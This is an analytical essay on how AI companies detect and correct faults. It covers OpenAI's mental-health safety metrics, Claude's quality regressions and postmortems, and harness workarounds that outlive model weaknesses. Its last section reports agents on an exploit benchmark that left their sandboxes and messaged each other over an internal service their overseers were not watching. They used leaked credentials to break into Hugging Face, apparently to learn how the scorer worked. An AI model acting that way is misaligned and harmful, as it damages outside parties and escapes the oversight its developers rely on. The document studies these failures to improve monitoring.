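Nearly three weeks before the lawsuit, the GPT-5 System Card reported that OpenAI was developing tests for emotional dependency and mental distress with the help of clinicians, and that such problems were hard to measure because they seemed rare. OpenAI released its August statement earlier than planned because of what it called "recent heartbreaking cases". A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that OpenAI would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. An improved default model followed on 3 October. Public cases seem to have sped up a correction already under way, though it is hard to tell from outside by how much.

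On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated how many users were in difficulty and how well the model responded.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Acceptable replies in hard tests, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
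| Acceptable replies in hard tests, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in failures on those tests | about 90% | about 60% | about 95% |
| Fall in poor replies in production traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

The drop in test failures is calculated from the two rows above it. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

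By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026, so 0.15% of weekly users rose from 750,000 people to more than 1.35 million.

OpenAI got the figures by writing detailed definitions of each kind of distress and of good and bad replies, having clinicians review them, and using automated systems to apply them to real conversations. Rare events are hard to count this way. If 100 messages in a million showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that found 90 of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest would flag about 1,090 messages, nearly 11 times the true number. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms and that small differences in method could change the estimates a lot.

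The test scores come from more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, graded by a model. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models had handled badly, so the August model was bound to do poorly, and almost any different model would have looked like an improvement. This may be why failures fell more on the tests than in production traffic in two of the three areas. The production figures probably better reflect what users experienced, but OpenAI gave only the size of each fall, not the starting rate. A 65% fall could mean that poor replies went from 20% of sensitive conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

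Clinicians also judged more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer poor ones than GPT-4o gave. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so part of the uncertainty is about what makes a reply good, and more accurate counting won't remove that part.

The 27% and 50% are still striking because OpenAI released the August model without knowing either figure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the tests for mental health and emotional reliance didn't exist at launch, and that OpenAI ran them on the model afterwards.

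The August statement was about long conversations, but none of the production figures separates them from short ones. OpenAI built a separate test from long conversations in which the model was likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on it. Outsiders can't check this on real traffic. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit of chatbots, points out that there is little clarity about how these systems behave across hundreds of millions of people, apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic.

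### From a special project to every release

OpenAI already tested every new model on suicide and self-harm, and in October it promised to do the same for emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), for the next release in November, included both new tests and early measurements from A/B tests. OpenAI said it would keep measuring real conversations after launch because an A/B test is too small to give precise rates for such rare events.

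GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance, though better than the August one. In early production traffic it seemed slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released it and promised to investigate. That may well have been sensible for such small differences, but it shows that a team that completes the first three steps at every release still has to decide how bad a result must be before acting on it.

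In its May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports how often four successive models avoided disallowed content in difficult conversations about self-harm. The scores rose and fell from model to model.

| Model | Acceptable replies |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 87.8% |

OpenAI runs these tests on deliberately hard cases and without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so the failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. The results still suggest that an improvement in one release can partly disappear in the next, which is a good reason to repeat the tests with every release.

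OpenAI now routinely tests long conversations too. The same card includes tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user talks with the model at length. Unlike a fixed list of earlier messages, a simulated user can react to what the new model writes, pressing on after a refusal or slowly changing the subject as a real user might.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) reported OpenAI's most direct later measurement of the old assumption. After new training, safe replies in difficult long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI again left out the underlying rates. But if safe replies in the suicide and self-harm conversations became one and a half times as common, they made up at most two-thirds of replies before the training, since the new share can't exceed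 100%. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had put its models' reliability in long conversations at over 95%.

The two figures come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other. But anyone who took the 95% to describe how ChatGPT behaves in long conversations would have been relying on another assumption that was outdated or had never been true.

The update also addressed risks that span several conversations. Someone may reveal an intention to cause harm on Monday, then ask a harmless-looking question in a new chat on Thursday. A test of a single conversation, however long, would not connect the two. ChatGPT can now keep short notes about earlier signs of serious risk for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, these notes and the new training improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In September 2026, OpenAI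 claimed further progress with GPT-6 Astra in cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

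## Claude's drops in quality that users noticed first

A chatbot can get worse even if nobody retrains it, because its answers also depend on the servers that run the model and the software around it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published accounts of two periods when this happened, in 2025 and 2026. Each time, Anthropic believed customers were getting roughly the Claude it had tested, and customers complained before the company knew what was wrong.

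In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers from Claude. At first, Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones. By late August the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, so it opened an investigation and found three separate bugs, which it explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

### Three bugs in August 2025

The longest-lasting bug was in routing. Anthropic had set up special servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. From 5 August, some ordinary short requests went to those servers and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests over its servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. Follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first, so a user whose first request was misrouted could get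 a long run of poor answers.

In another bug, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The last bug affected how Claude chooses each token. The model calculates how likely every possible next token is, then picks at random among the most likely. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. New code exposed a fault in this method. It sometimes returned completely wrong results, which could exclude the most likely token.

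| Bug | Began | Share of requests | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | From 4 September, reaching all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted text | 25 August | Not published | 2 September |
| Token choice | 25 or 26 August | Not published | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The token bug's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers added a workaround because Claude sometimes dropped its most likely token. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, but it had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method. While investigating, they happened to learn that the exact method was no longer too slow to use, which corrected an outdated assumption.

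User reports also led Anthropic to correct its account of which models the token bug had affected. On 9 September, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an Anthropic notice that listed the bug as resolved and named Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as the affected models. Three days later, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 after engineers noticed user reports consistent with the same bug.

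### A small fault in a large average

Anthropic had been checking Claude with benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements. Engineers also tried the model themselves and released changes to small groups first. The company concluded that its tests were too noisy and "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting".

One reason it gave is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a corrupted token puts a syntax error in a program, Claude may see the error message and correct the line. A benchmark that checks only whether the finished program works would record a success, even though the user saw the strange mistake and waited for Claude to fix it.

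Averages hide a fault even when Claude doesn't recover from it. In a hypothetical example, an assistant completes 80% of tasks when requests are routed correctly but only 60% when they go to the wrong server. The table applies these rates to the shares of Sonnet 4 requests that the routing bug affected at first and in its worst hour. The third column gives the number of tasks needed both before and after the fault begins for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance threshold.

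| Share of requests misdirected | Average success rate | Test tasks needed each time | Users with 50 requests who meet the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | 79.84% | about 980,000 | 33% |
| 16% | 76.8% | about 2,600 | over 99.9% |

At 0.8%, the average falls by less than 0.2 percentage points, but a third of these users get at least one misdirected answer.

The last column applies if the system sends each request to a random server. If all 50 of a user's requests went to the same server, only 0.8% of users would encounter the fault, but they would get 50 bad answers each. The real bug was somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic found that about 30% of people using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

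An engineer who compared the two kinds of server would need only about 80 tasks on each to have the same chance of detecting the fault. But she would first have to suspect that the kind of server mattered. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic's staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change, which looked like standard maintenance.

A test also has to go through the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic ran regular evaluations before these bugs, but only afterwards promised to run them continuously on its live systems to catch errors like the routing error.

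### Conversations that engineers couldn't read

Anthropic's privacy rules made the investigation harder. They limit how and when engineers can look at customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects customers, but it also kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

User reports only partly solve this problem. If 40 people send in answers containing stray Thai words, engineers can study those 40 answers but can't tell whether the fault affects one answer in a thousand or one in a million. They also don't see faulty answers when users just ask again instead of reporting them.

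A program could count some symptoms without showing anyone the text. Thai characters in answers to English questions are a good candidate because they should normally be very rare. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a test works for symptoms that someone can describe in advance, but slightly worse reasoning has no symptom of that kind. Anthropic also fixed the corrupted text faster than the other bugs, perhaps because complaints about it were so specific.

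### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent and more forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributed the complaints to three changes to the harness, the software that gives the model its context and tools.

| Change | In force | Days | What tests showed meanwhile |
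| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less thinking by default | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted repeatedly | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | No fault |
| Strict limits on the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | 4 | No decline at first, then a 3% drop in a broader set of tests |

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude's default thinking setting from high to medium because, at high, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It had measured the loss of intelligence and considered it acceptable. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and it eventually restored high as the default. An average over mostly routine tasks may have hidden a bigger loss on difficult ones, though Anthropic doesn't break down its results by difficulty.

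A bug caused the deletion of Claude's reasoning. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead, it cleared reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working without its record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

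The length limits were 25 words between Claude's uses of its tools and usually 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had tested them internally for weeks and found no harm. It discovered the 3% drop while investigating the complaints, when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran more tests. So the complaints, most of which must have been about earlier faults, helped to expose a new one within four days.

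The 3% drop appeared in one of several evaluations, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it ran. If it ran 20, one could easily show a drop by chance. But both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed the drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Whether the promises of 2025 helped

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive evaluations. It also promised continuous tests on live systems and better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy. The 2026 account doesn't mention any of these measures or any fault they caught. It says Anthropic could "immediately" confirm that its servers and its API (the interface through which programs send requests to Claude) were working properly. This is consistent with the continuous tests being in place, but other checks might have given the same answer.

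Anthropic had promised to monitor the part of the system that failed in 2025, but the next faults were in another part. Even if the promised monitoring existed, it was probably in the wrong place to catch them. If Claude Code deletes the reasoning before sending a request, the servers can process that request perfectly and still return an answer that doesn't take the earlier reasoning into account.

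Anthropic began investigating sooner in 2026, in early March, the same month as the first change. But it again found complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its staff's use reproduced the problems at first. The reduced thinking lasted 34 days, while the first fix for the routing bug came 30 days after the bug began.

At least one other fault was much shorter. A member of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that a harness problem introduced on 26 January 2026 was gone two days later. He thanked people for reporting it, so users may have found this one as well.

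Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, which should expose more of the faults that customers encounter. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to release changes gradually if they might make Claude less intelligent.

### Users who did their own measuring

Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chip maker AMD, had free access to her own team's conversations with Claude, which Anthropic's engineers lacked. On 2 April 2026 she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions recorded since the end of January. *La directrice de l'IA d'AMD critique vivement Claude Code d'Anthropic* (2026), an article on the French site Developpez, reports that Claude read 6.6 files for every one it edited in January and February, but only 2.0 in March. Her team also had a script that detected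 when Claude stopped early, denied responsibility for errors or asked for needless permission. It found no cases before 8 March and 173 in the next 17 days.

Her figures are much better evidence than a remark that Claude feels lazy, but they come from one team, whose work may have changed between February and March. The zero is also informative only if the script was running before 8 March.

Laurenzo may have been right that Claude's quality declined but wrong about the cause. She linked the decline to a February change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, replied that the change affected only the display and suggested raising the thinking setting, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. The lower default for that setting, which began on 4 March, fits her timing better. But when Cherny's explanation appeared,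 Anthropic had not yet told users about the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning.

Other outsiders run the same test every day. The makers of one Claude Code tracker started it because of the 2025 bugs, according to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. It initially used 50 programming tasks a day. If Claude solves about half of them, a day's score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Detecting a three-point fall would take about 4,400 attempts before the fall and another 4,400 after it, with each set taking nearly three months of daily runs.

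On Hacker News, a co-author of the benchmark SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. The tracker's author put the cost of 50 daily tasks at $100 to $150 at API prices. At that rate, the recommended version would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day, which is a lot for a volunteer but not for Anthropic.

A small test can detect slighter declines if its questions are chosen carefully. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, screened 2,336 questions and found that Claude Opus 5.5 got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, so a slight decline would hardly show on those. The project kept 78 that the model sometimes solved and asked them daily from 24 September 2026. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that, which is no detectable decline. But each comparison had a standard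 error of 1.8 points, so the test would miss a real fall of three points more often than not. The project also keeps the version and settings of Claude Code fixed. This helps to isolate changes in the model and servers, but it means the test would probably have missed all three changes that Anthropic blamed in April.

### Complaints about models that hadn't changed

Some reported declines aren't real. During the 2026 dispute, people shared benchmark results that seemed to show a steep fall in Claude's performance. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the two scores came from different sets of tasks, and that the results differed only slightly on the tasks common to both.

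People's standards can also rise while a model stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer, call a tie or rate both as bad. They selected 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

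The share of votes rejecting both answers averaged about 17% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet when voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the beginning. They seem to have become harder to satisfy without getting worse at comparing answers.

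A change in who votes can't explain all of the rise, because it also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, as far as internet addresses can identify them. Harder questions might explain some of it, since the rise was smaller, at 1.30 points a month, for easy questions in English. The researchers had only labels describing the questions, not their text. They also can't tell whether voters came to want better answers or learned to spot more flaws.

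Users' standards can rise while the model itself also changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that in 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", while the company denied any significant changes to its models after release. Chen and colleagues cite Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024), who found that ChatGPT's underlying model handled several kinds of task differently in June 2023 than in March.

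Complaints can also understate a problem, because users who blame their own instructions have no reason to report it. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users assumed the problem was their own during the seven weeks before Anthropic explained the faults.

Timing helps to distinguish rising standards from a drop in quality. Standards on Chatbot Arena rose gradually, and for nearly all models together. A jump in complaints about one product within a few days is much more likely to mean that something broke. In the Arena study, Chen and colleagues corrected for the gradual rise by subtracting the change they had measured on pairs involving only other models. This reduced the average monthly rise in rejections among 18 frequently judged models from 1.40 points to 0.19.

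A developer can get a similar correction from a gradual release by comparing complaints from users with and without a change. Suppose each group has 100,000 users, and 1,000 complain without the change and 1,200 with it. The difference is more than four times its standard error of about 47. Rising standards and alarming posts online should affect both groups about equally, so they can't easily explain the difference. The same numbers from two successive weeks would be much weaker evidence. But the method works only for changes that the developer thinks might affect quality, and in August 2025 Anthropic regarded the change that spread its routing bug as routine.

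## Workarounds built for weaknesses a model no longer has

When Claude Code got worse in 2026, its users complained. Few users will complain when a developer still assumes a weakness that its model no longer has, because the product works as well as it did before. But it may be slower and more expensive than necessary, or do less than it could. Developers often build such assumptions into the harness.

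### What a harness does

A language model takes in text and produces text. To make it fix a bug or build a website, a developer needs software, called a harness, that prompts the model for the next command, runs it, adds the result to the record and repeats this. Claude's API keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the earlier conversation, the tool descriptions and the instructions every time, as Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains. The harness also determines what to cut when the record gets too long, what happens when a command fails, and which actions need a person's permission.

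These choices can matter a lot. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Those scores represent one and six completed tasks, so the exact ratio means little.

Many parts of a harness exist because a model once did something badly. In a March 2026 engineering post, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic wrote that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own", and that these can quickly become outdated as models improve.

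### Context anxiety

His main example concerns the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached this limit, which developers called context anxiety. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

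Cognition tried telling the model not to finish early, and had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It then found that it worked well to switch on a version with a million-token context window but cap use at 200,000 tokens.

The usual way to handle a long task is compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier conversation and the same agent carries on. With compaction, Sonnet 4.5 still finished tasks too early, so Anthropic's harness instead cleared the context window and started a new agent with a written handover. These context resets solved the problem but made the harness slower and more complicated and used more tokens.

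Anthropic then ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Rajasekaran wrote, a little more cautiously, that Opus 4.5 had "largely removed" it. He dropped the resets and let the agent work in one continuous session, with compaction.

The weakness was probably real, since two companies ran into it, but there is less evidence that it disappeared. Anthropic hasn't published a count of how often either model quit early. *Scaling Managed Agents* also promotes a service in which Anthropic maintains the harness for its customers, and that service looks more attractive the faster harnesses go out of date. A developer that stayed with Sonnet 4.5 because Opus models are more expensive would still have needed the resets.

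### Why ordinary use couldn't reveal the change

Anthropic doesn't say whether the resets were on when it noticed that Opus 4.5 behaved differently. If they were, the record could look the same whether or not the model would have quit early, because a working reset clears the context window before the model gets close to the limit.

With Cognition's trick, the model always has at least 800,000 tokens left, so even a million recorded sessions would include none in which it was near its limit. Monitoring fails at the first of the five steps from event to correction because the workaround prevents the situation in which the weakness would show. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the data that could correct the assumption don't exist, whereas the seaweed farmers had the data and didn't use them.

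Routine evaluation may not help either. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) advises customers to rerun their evaluations when a new model comes out. If the new model passes with the resets on, the developer learns that the combination works, but not whether the resets are still needed. Testing the whole live system would have exposed the boiler company's new search tool, but it can't show that a workaround has become unnecessary.

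Some workarounds do leave evidence in the logs. Rajasekaran's harness included an evaluator, a second agent that tried out each finished app and listed its faults. If the evaluator stops finding faults, the developer can see that and ask whether it is still worth paying for or has become too lenient.

### The hot stove effect

People have a similar problem when they learn only from the options they choose. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. Someone who overrates a restaurant goes back and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it after one bad meal stays away and keeps the wrong impression.

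The effect doesn't require complete avoidance. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which a person tries something twice, then tries it ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. The results are normally distributed with a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Someone whose first two tries average +1 can expect a final average of about +0.17, because ten new results dilute the good start, while someone who starts at −1 can expect about −0.67. Although everyone calculates their average correctly, 58.7% of people end up with a negative one, and the mean of all their averages is −0.141.

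Pessimism can also reinforce itself. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) studies people who decide when to stop searching and wrongly expect bad luck to be followed by good. If they become willing to settle for less, they keep searching only after a worse start. They then expect a bigger recovery than they get, which makes them more pessimistic.

The hot stove effect explains why a team is more likely to notice that it has overestimated a model than that it has underestimated it. A team that wrongly expects long sessions to work will see them fail, but one that resets every session early won't find out whether the resets were needed. In Denrell's example, the bias comes from bad luck in the first few tries and fades as results accumulate. The developers in this case were right about Sonnet 4.5, and then the model changed. A thousand sessions with Sonnet 4.5 provide little evidence about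 Opus 4.5, and may well make a team more confident that it needs the resets.

Other people can break the pattern. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, notes that friends and bosses expose us to things we would otherwise avoid. Similarly, a newcomer who builds a harness for Opus 4.5 from scratch has no reason to include resets, and may find that the model does fine without them.

Denrell and March also found a drawback to correcting the bias. People who adapt more slowly or less precisely are less likely to reject a good option too soon, but more likely to persist with a bad one. If a team keeps switching off a workaround the model still needs, more sessions will fail.

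### Removing one part at a time

Rajasekaran first tried to simplify his harness by cutting it back radically. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time and checked the effect.

The harness had divided the work into sprints, each covering one feature. When Opus 4.6 was released while he was doing this, he could remove the sprints, and the model still built software coherently for more than two hours. He kept the planner, an agent that turned a short request into a full specification, because the model built simpler apps without it. He also kept the evaluator, but ran it once at the end instead of after every sprint. The evaluator wasted money on tasks the new model did reliably, but was still useful on harder ones. In a test with a music production program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the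 timeline.

This was sensible engineering, but not a controlled experiment. The model changed along the way, and Anthropic gives no scores for the individual removals.

Removing a workaround can also show that the old assumption still holds. Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5 wrote itself a lot of notes, and tried relying on these instead of Devin's own memory system. Performance fell because the notes left out important details.

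Reliable tests are expensive. The music program took about four hours and $124 to build. Programming tasks can be much cheaper. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports $4.66 per task for GPT-6 Astra in one simple harness. Suppose a harness has six removable parts and succeeds 80% of the time. The team has to test seven versions: the full harness and six versions that each lack one part. The last column of the table shows the drop in success rate that the team would have about an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance threshold.

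| Runs per version | Total runs | Cost at $124 a run | Cost at $4.66 a run | Detectable fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | $868 | $33 | None |
| 10 | 70 | $8,680 | $326 | From 80% to 20% |
| 294 | 2,058 | about $255,000 | about $9,600 | From 80% to 70% |

The team would need to repeat the test for each new model. It also has to check for parts that compensate for the same weakness. If a harness uses both reminders and resets to counter context anxiety, removing either may do no harm, while removing both brings the problem back. The team should therefore leave the first part out while it tests the second.

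### Tests of newer models with less scaffolding

The most careful removal study so far concerns agents that build machine learning models. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, held the model, hardware and time fixed and varied the harness. By far the biggest improvement came from letting the model read files and run commands itself, instead of writing a program for the harness to run. Once it could do that, none of the usual additions helped significantly, and some seem to have done harm. On 14 tasks from past data science competitions, a single agent using the model GLM 5.2 won a medal 55.7% of the time, while three agents that worked in parallel and could message one another did so 33.3% of the time.

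The single agent also won medals in 62.5% of a larger set of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the published harnesses tested with GLM 5.2. With the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, one older style of harness did slightly better on average than the single agent, though the difference could be chance. We would expect roughly this pattern if the extra parts make up for abilities that weaker models lack. But less scaffolding wasn't always cheaper. The single agent kept resending its growing history, so its tokens cost $12.12 a run, about six times the token cost of one of the elaborate harnesses.

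Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their estimates are imprecise. More runs would take a lot of computing time, since testing just one version three times on each of the benchmark's 75 tasks, at 24 hours per run, takes 5,400 hours on a powerful processor.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, fit the same pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% in a minimal harness and 63.7% in its developer's own. The corresponding scores for the later Gemini 3 Pro were 74.2% and 76.2%. The models and harnesses come from different companies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

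Developers' additions to a harness don't necessarily help, even when the model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one coding harness with a fixed model. Brilliantov and colleagues report that it found no statistically significant improvement. But with 50 tasks, each run twice, the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

Li and colleagues provide the best reason not to simplify every harness. They tested five models in four harnesses, plus two harnesses made by the models' developers. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% in a lean harness called PI and 49% in the more elaborate OpenHands. Claude Opus 5 did better in OpenHands, where it solved 57%, compared with 30% in PI. A team that tested only Astra might conclude that strong models no longer need so much support and simplify its harness. If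 it then switched to Claude, its product could get much worse.

One difference is that PI sets no default time limit on commands. Astra usually set its own limit, but 34 PI runs across the models got stuck on a command that never finished. The harnesses differ in many other ways, so the missing limit can't explain the whole gap between Astra and Claude.

Old weaknesses can also return. *AutoLab* (2026) tested four more recent models, including GPT-5.4, in a minimal harness designed for short code edits, and the models tended to submit their work too early. The researchers added instructions to keep going, much as Cognition had done for Sonnet 4.5. The cause may have been different, but a developer that had deleted such instructions would have needed to restore them.

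Harness components that suit the current model still help. *Harness^2* (2026) removed groups of components from a harness tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Removing the scripts lowered the score on office tasks by 7.4 points.

### When a safeguard has had no incidents

*Agent Harness Design* recommends that developers regularly ask "what can I stop doing?" For resets, the question helps developers avoid wasting tokens on ones they no longer need. Applying it to safeguards is riskier, because removing one that is still needed can lead to the loss of a customer's data.

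Suppose an agent has to ask a person before it deletes files, and nobody has lost a file in 10,000 sessions. Whether the agent still needs this safeguard depends on how often it asked to delete something it shouldn't have, since the safeguard may have prevented the losses. If people refused 30 such requests, removing the safeguard would probably lead to about 30 harmful deletions in the next 10,000 sessions. Even if they refused none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 10,000 sessions, or 300 in a million. If the harness never let the agent request a deletion, developers can't estimate the rate from these sessions.

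A safer test is to remove the safeguard in a closed environment with copies of the files. This produces the missing evidence without endangering the originals, although a model that recognises the test may behave more carefully than it would with real users.

Some safeguards also become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic's early agents kept the access tokens for customers' systems in the same place where Claude's code ran, so an attacker who tricked Claude into reading the tokens could steal them. One remedy is to limit what each token permits, but *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and a more capable model might find a way around the limit. Anthropic instead moved the tokens to where Claude's code couldn't reach them.

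## AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026, and who noticed

Developers test how well a model can hack by putting it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside. OpenAI had some reason to expect its agents to stay inside. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a sandbox blocked earlier models, they stopped and returned to the user. A newer model often kept trying. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been in sandboxes broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

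### What OpenAI believed about its agents' isolation

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, the company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and didn't intend to release.

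OpenAI was wrong to believe that these agents couldn't reach the open internet and that each of them was working alone. It let in investigators from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages in an internal service they all used. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were at most about 6% of the total.

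The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Some of the ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible, which helps explain why so many agents reached outside systems. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. According to OpenAI's report, the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and in both explanations they were trying to pass a test.

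### What the records contained

METR's team worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI had recorded. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning. In one passage that OpenAI has published, an agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized."

So the first of the five steps from event to correction had succeeded. The failure was mostly at the second, because nobody was routinely counting how often agents went outside their permitted area. OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' reasoning, but it had concentrated on the agents its staff used for coding rather than on research tests. It doesn't explain this choice. One possible reason is the belief that a sandbox keeps everything in, which would make counting attempts to leave it seem like a waste of effort.

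Monitoring customers' use of OpenAI's products probably wouldn't have corrected the belief either. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents attacked infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the agents the instructions and harness from its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. A company could therefore monitor its production traffic carefully, find almost no such attacks, and still be badly wrong about what the same model does in a test.

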